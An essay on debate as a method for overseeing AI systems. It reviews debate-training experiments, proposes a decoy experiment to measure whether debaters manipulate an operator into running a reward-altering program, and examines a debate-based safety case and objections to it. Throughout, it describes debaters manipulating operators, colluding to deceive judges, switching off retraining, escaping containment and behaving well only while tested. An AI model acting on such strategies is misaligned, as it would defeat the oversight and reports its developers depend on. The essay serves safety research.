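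How the operator reads the debate may also matter. In the study by Liu and colleagues, participants who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Attention to evidence may protect people, or careful readers may be more likely to notice it. Liu and colleagues suggest testing checklists with which judges would assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before deciding. A checklist could also include whether a debater has requested any action other than a verdict, which an operator would notice more easily than a subtle fallacy.

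### Training the debaters

The trials so far used models as their developers released them. Training the models to debate is a harder test, because it reinforces whatever wins, including tricks the released models never used.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on QuALITY without telling them the right answers during training. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, while training a single adviser to convince the judge brought no such gain. Each debater argued for an assigned answer, so the experiment could not show whether debaters would choose true answers for themselves.

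Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, attempted the more ambitious prover-estimator design, in which Alice splits a claim into parts and Bob gives each part a probability. Both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, both far more capable, decided whether the final sub-claims were true. Bob's training penalized the squared error

(p − y)²

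where p is Bob's probability and y is 1 for a true sub-claim and 0 for a false one. Always answering 0.5 therefore costs 0.25 each time, and Bob can do better only by learning to tell true sub-claims from false ones.

Bob, the estimator, barely learned, and its accuracy hovered around 0.6 over as many as 100 rounds of training. Alice's average reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the starting model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did not learn steadily either. In a sample debate, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob answered close to 0.5 at every level.

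Guan and Hou conclude that an equilibrium can reward honesty in theory while training gives the debaters no usable path toward it. They deny that small models explain the whole failure, but they list model size and computing power among their limitations. Their largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds. If Alice can't divide a claim into relevant parts, the debate doesn't test the theory. The experiment also contained no deliberately hidden flaws, which are the problem the design is supposed to solve.

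Kenton and colleagues used a model that could learn its task, and the results were much better. On mathematics problems that the model had not trained on, accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers instead of a judge, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic helped more later in training. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but declined without one, as the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Developers who lack the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment.

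When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, letting the solver reply to the critic raised the judge's accuracy nearly to that of a normal judge without a rebuttal. This may explain why Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from rebuttals, since a judge who can check the critic's claims needs a reply less. An operator facing much more capable debaters would probably be closer to the weakened judge.

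Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with another recent experiment, in which accuracy also rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious criticisms. They think the debaters in that experiment had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began. Even in their own work, they found the game hard to balance. The solver needed more training to reach its peak, and length limits kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

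They also matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training, which gives a rough idea of debates between unequal opponents. Against a fixed critic, solvers kept improving their win rate until about 40% of the way through the training run, while critics improved mainly during the first quarter. A debater that falls behind while the other is learning quickly will therefore lose more often, though these figures measure only wins, not whether the judge was right.

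In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied the gap in ability between debaters and judge. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate succeeded more often than three other oversight games at the same gap, but all four did worse as the system under oversight grew stronger. Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would oppose each other faithfully, but warned that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

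The research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute for training in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). For each question, a model writes a pool of N answers, which the judge scores and the researchers rank from worst (1) to best (N). If they draw n answers at random and keep the highest-ranked one, the answer with rank r is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

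As n grows, selection makes the answers the judge prefers more likely, much as training would. On programming questions, this selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop in accuracy. A rebuttal helped further on programming questions and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

In Arcadia Alignment's tests, selecting the best criticisms as well as the best answers made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, saw a benefit only when the critic trained alongside the solver. Choosing the best of ten or twenty answers applies much less optimization pressure than a full training run, so a fixed critic may be enough until the proposer learns how to beat it. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 questions. For both reasons, they don't justify leaving the critic untrained.

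### An experiment in which the operator can act

In all of these experiments, only the judge's verdict affected the debaters' scores. A debater could win by misleading the judge, but it gained nothing by getting the judge to do anything other than rule in its favor. Persuading one of Carro and colleagues' participants to run a program, for example, would not have changed anyone's score. The lack of such attempts is therefore no evidence of how debaters would behave if they stood to gain from them. The agents that studied their automated scorer in July 2026 did stand to gain from doing so.

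A safe experiment would give the operator a harmless action that appears to change the reward. For instance, the operator could judge debates at a computer with no network connection. One program on that computer rewrites a file, and the instructions tell the debaters that this file determines who won. The researchers store the real verdicts elsewhere, so running the program damages nothing. They could then measure:

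- how often a debater recommends the program when it is ahead, level or behind
- how often the operator runs it, with and without an opponent
- how often an opponent warns the operator in time, and how often it warns about nothing
- how often the operator notices a failed attempt and makes the debater lose for it

These measurements would replace the guesses in the earlier calculations. Suppose a lone debater gets the operator to run the program in 20% of conversations, and a debater with an honest opponent succeeds in 8%. The opponent then blocks 60% of the attempts that would have worked (1 − 0.08/0.20). The researchers would have to repeat the experiment with both debaters attacking, because an attacking debater may warn the operator less. They should also score the verdicts separately, since an operator can name the right winner and still run the program.

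A debater might recommend the program for an innocent reason, such as to check a calculation. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) runs each question twice, with the agent arguing for a different side each time, and compares the agent's scores. A similar test could help distinguish innocent recommendations from manipulation by running each debate twice and changing only whether the debaters believe that the program affects their reward. If they recommend it more often when they believe it does, the reward is probably the reason.

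Such an experiment could reveal a danger more easily than it could rule one out. If no operator runs the program in n independent debates, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would therefore take 3,000 debates without a failure. Keeping the total risk of 1,000 debates under 1% requires a rate below one in 100,000, and showing that would take 300,000 such debates, or 75,000 hours at fifteen minutes each.

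Selecting the most effective attempts would make better use of the operators' time. If 1% of a debater's messages contain a trick that works, drawing ten messages and keeping the most effective one finds such a trick about 9.6% of the time, and drawing a hundred finds one about 63% of the time. This method can find only tricks that the model already produces occasionally. Full training could discover others, but it would also produce a model that is good at manipulating operators, which the researchers would have to contain or delete.

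The results could be too reassuring, because a capable debater may recognize the decoy and behave well for the duration of the test. A debater might also ignore the file because it is a small prize, but still manipulate the operator when doing so could give it long-term control over its rewards. The results could instead be too alarming if the operators are paid volunteers who know that the computer is isolated, since they have little reason to refuse to run a program. The operators in the test should therefore be the staff who will judge the real debates, with the same training and instructions.

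### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe to use, with evidence for each step. It explains how test results, theory and precautions together support that conclusion, since even good test results are not enough alone. In 2025 Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched a safety case for a system that is trained through debate and helps a company with AI research.

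The company uses two copies of the system. One copy answers developers' questions but cannot run code. The other works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. The argument for the copy in the data centre has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
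2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction ε of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate from rising above ε while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

For the first claim, developers can check that further training brings little improvement. They also need evidence that the system isn't avoiding some strategy that would get more reward, for example by never using a good counterargument so that training doesn't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues call this evidence an exploration guarantee and say that nobody yet knows how to obtain one. One of their ideas is to hold Alice's strategy fixed and keep training Bob against it. If Alice's reward does not fall much, Alice was probably not holding back.

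The second claim depends on a theorem about the debate rules and on good human input. A model imitates human judges, so people must not make large systematic errors on the questions they answer, and the model must imitate them faithfully. Trial debates about mathematics, where researchers know the answers, could support this. Buhl and colleagues expect it to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. The finding that more than two in five participants picked the false statement even after a debate suggests this expectation is right, although the participants were not experts and the debates were very short.

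A system may behave differently once people start to use it, so debaters continue to argue over each answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the system on the results. The finished paper must also win several separate debates before anyone relies on it. If each debate misses a false paper 10% of the time and the errors are independent, three debates will all miss it only once in 1,000 times. But a trick that works on the judge in one debate will probably work in the other two, in which case the extra debates add almost no protection.

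The fourth claim applies only where the company can tolerate some errors. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if the worst loss from a single decision, multiplied by the number of decisions made before the next retraining, is small compared with what is at stake overall. They assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it can, as though the system were scheming. Whether a setting is low-stakes then depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause the harm.

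Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions before a reset, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad. On average, it takes one bad action. If sabotaging a research project requires ten, the chance of sabotage is about one in nine million. If one is enough, the chance is about 63%. Whether an error rate is tolerable therefore depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause harm.

### How a manipulated operator would break it

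One message may be enough to persuade a member of staff to run a program. The sketch's main argument does not cover this, because it concerns the copy in the data centre. Buhl and colleagues leave the copy that talks to developers to a separate argument, which would have to deal with persuasion and blackmail of staff. They propose logging and monitoring that copy's conversations and preventing it from running code, but developers who have read its answers can still run code themselves.

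Manipulation during training would do more damage, because it would undermine the evidence for the other claims. A debater that controls the verdicts could earn a steady reward, and the developers might mistake this for the plateau they expect near an equilibrium. The theorem would no longer apply, since it assumes that the judge decides who wins. If the developers used the altered verdicts to train the model that imitates human judges, that model would learn to repeat them, and continued training would keep rewarding the system for the wrong thing. The debater could also manipulate the staff into switching off the retraining, and Buhl and colleagues note that a full safety case may need evidence that the system won't disable it.

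An exploration guarantee requires evidence that a debater has not missed any strategy with a much higher reward. If manipulating the operator earns the highest reward, a debater that explores thoroughly will find that strategy. This weakens one reason to hope that a debater won't pursue control of the verdict, which is that it may never succeed at this during training. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that more exploration may not help if the reward is wrong. Developers would therefore have to secure the operator and the record of verdicts before encouraging the debaters to explore thoroughly.

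### Objections and replies

A commenter on the sketch predicted that the debaters, the model imitating the human judge, or all three together would convince a person to let them out. The commenter also expected two debaters far more capable than people to end up in a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" rather than explaining difficult truths. One of the researchers behind the sketch agreed that the claim about low stakes was the sketch's weakest part. The researcher accepted that persuasion could lead people to abandon the precautions, and said the sketch had not emphasized this enough.

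The researcher remained more optimistic than the commenter, expecting a period in which other safeguards could contain these risks while debate caught subtler sabotage. The commenter expected little or no time between AI systems competent enough to help and systems far beyond human ability. The researcher replied to the tug-of-war point that when a debate narrows to one point, a debater can lose over a single inconsistency or manipulative move, whereas in an ordinary debate it could hide the move among many other claims. This helps only if the judge recognizes the move in time.

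Another commenter argued that the exploration guarantee assumes away most of the problem. A system might know a password that people could check instantly but could never be found by trial and error. To guarantee that training draws out such knowledge, developers would need a system that already tries to tell them everything they can verify, which is close to having an aligned system. The commenter thought weaker guarantees were feasible for less capable systems. Since the sketch assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman, the objection mainly limits how far developers could extend the argument.

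Wei Dai worried about how unfamiliar questions would affect the judges. A person who has never considered a type of question may answer in confusion, or a debater may find a strange input that works on a person as a "jailbreak" works on a language model. Either could happen during training, before any safeguards on the system's use apply. Irving replied that his team was looking for rules that would make the system report uncertainty when a debate takes the judge too far from questions people usually answer well. He compared this to using Newton's physics only within the range where people have tested it.

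Such a rule might also protect the operator, because a message designed to take control of someone may look unlike an ordinary argument. It would not stop a debater that asks the operator to run a program to check a result, which is a normal request in computer security. Irving accepted that the rule would also leave many questions unanswered, but he thought people could manage with this limit unless competition between AI systems made the missing answers essential. Wei Dai was less hopeful, because people cannot say exactly where their own theories stop being reliable, and an adversary would look for places just beyond that point.
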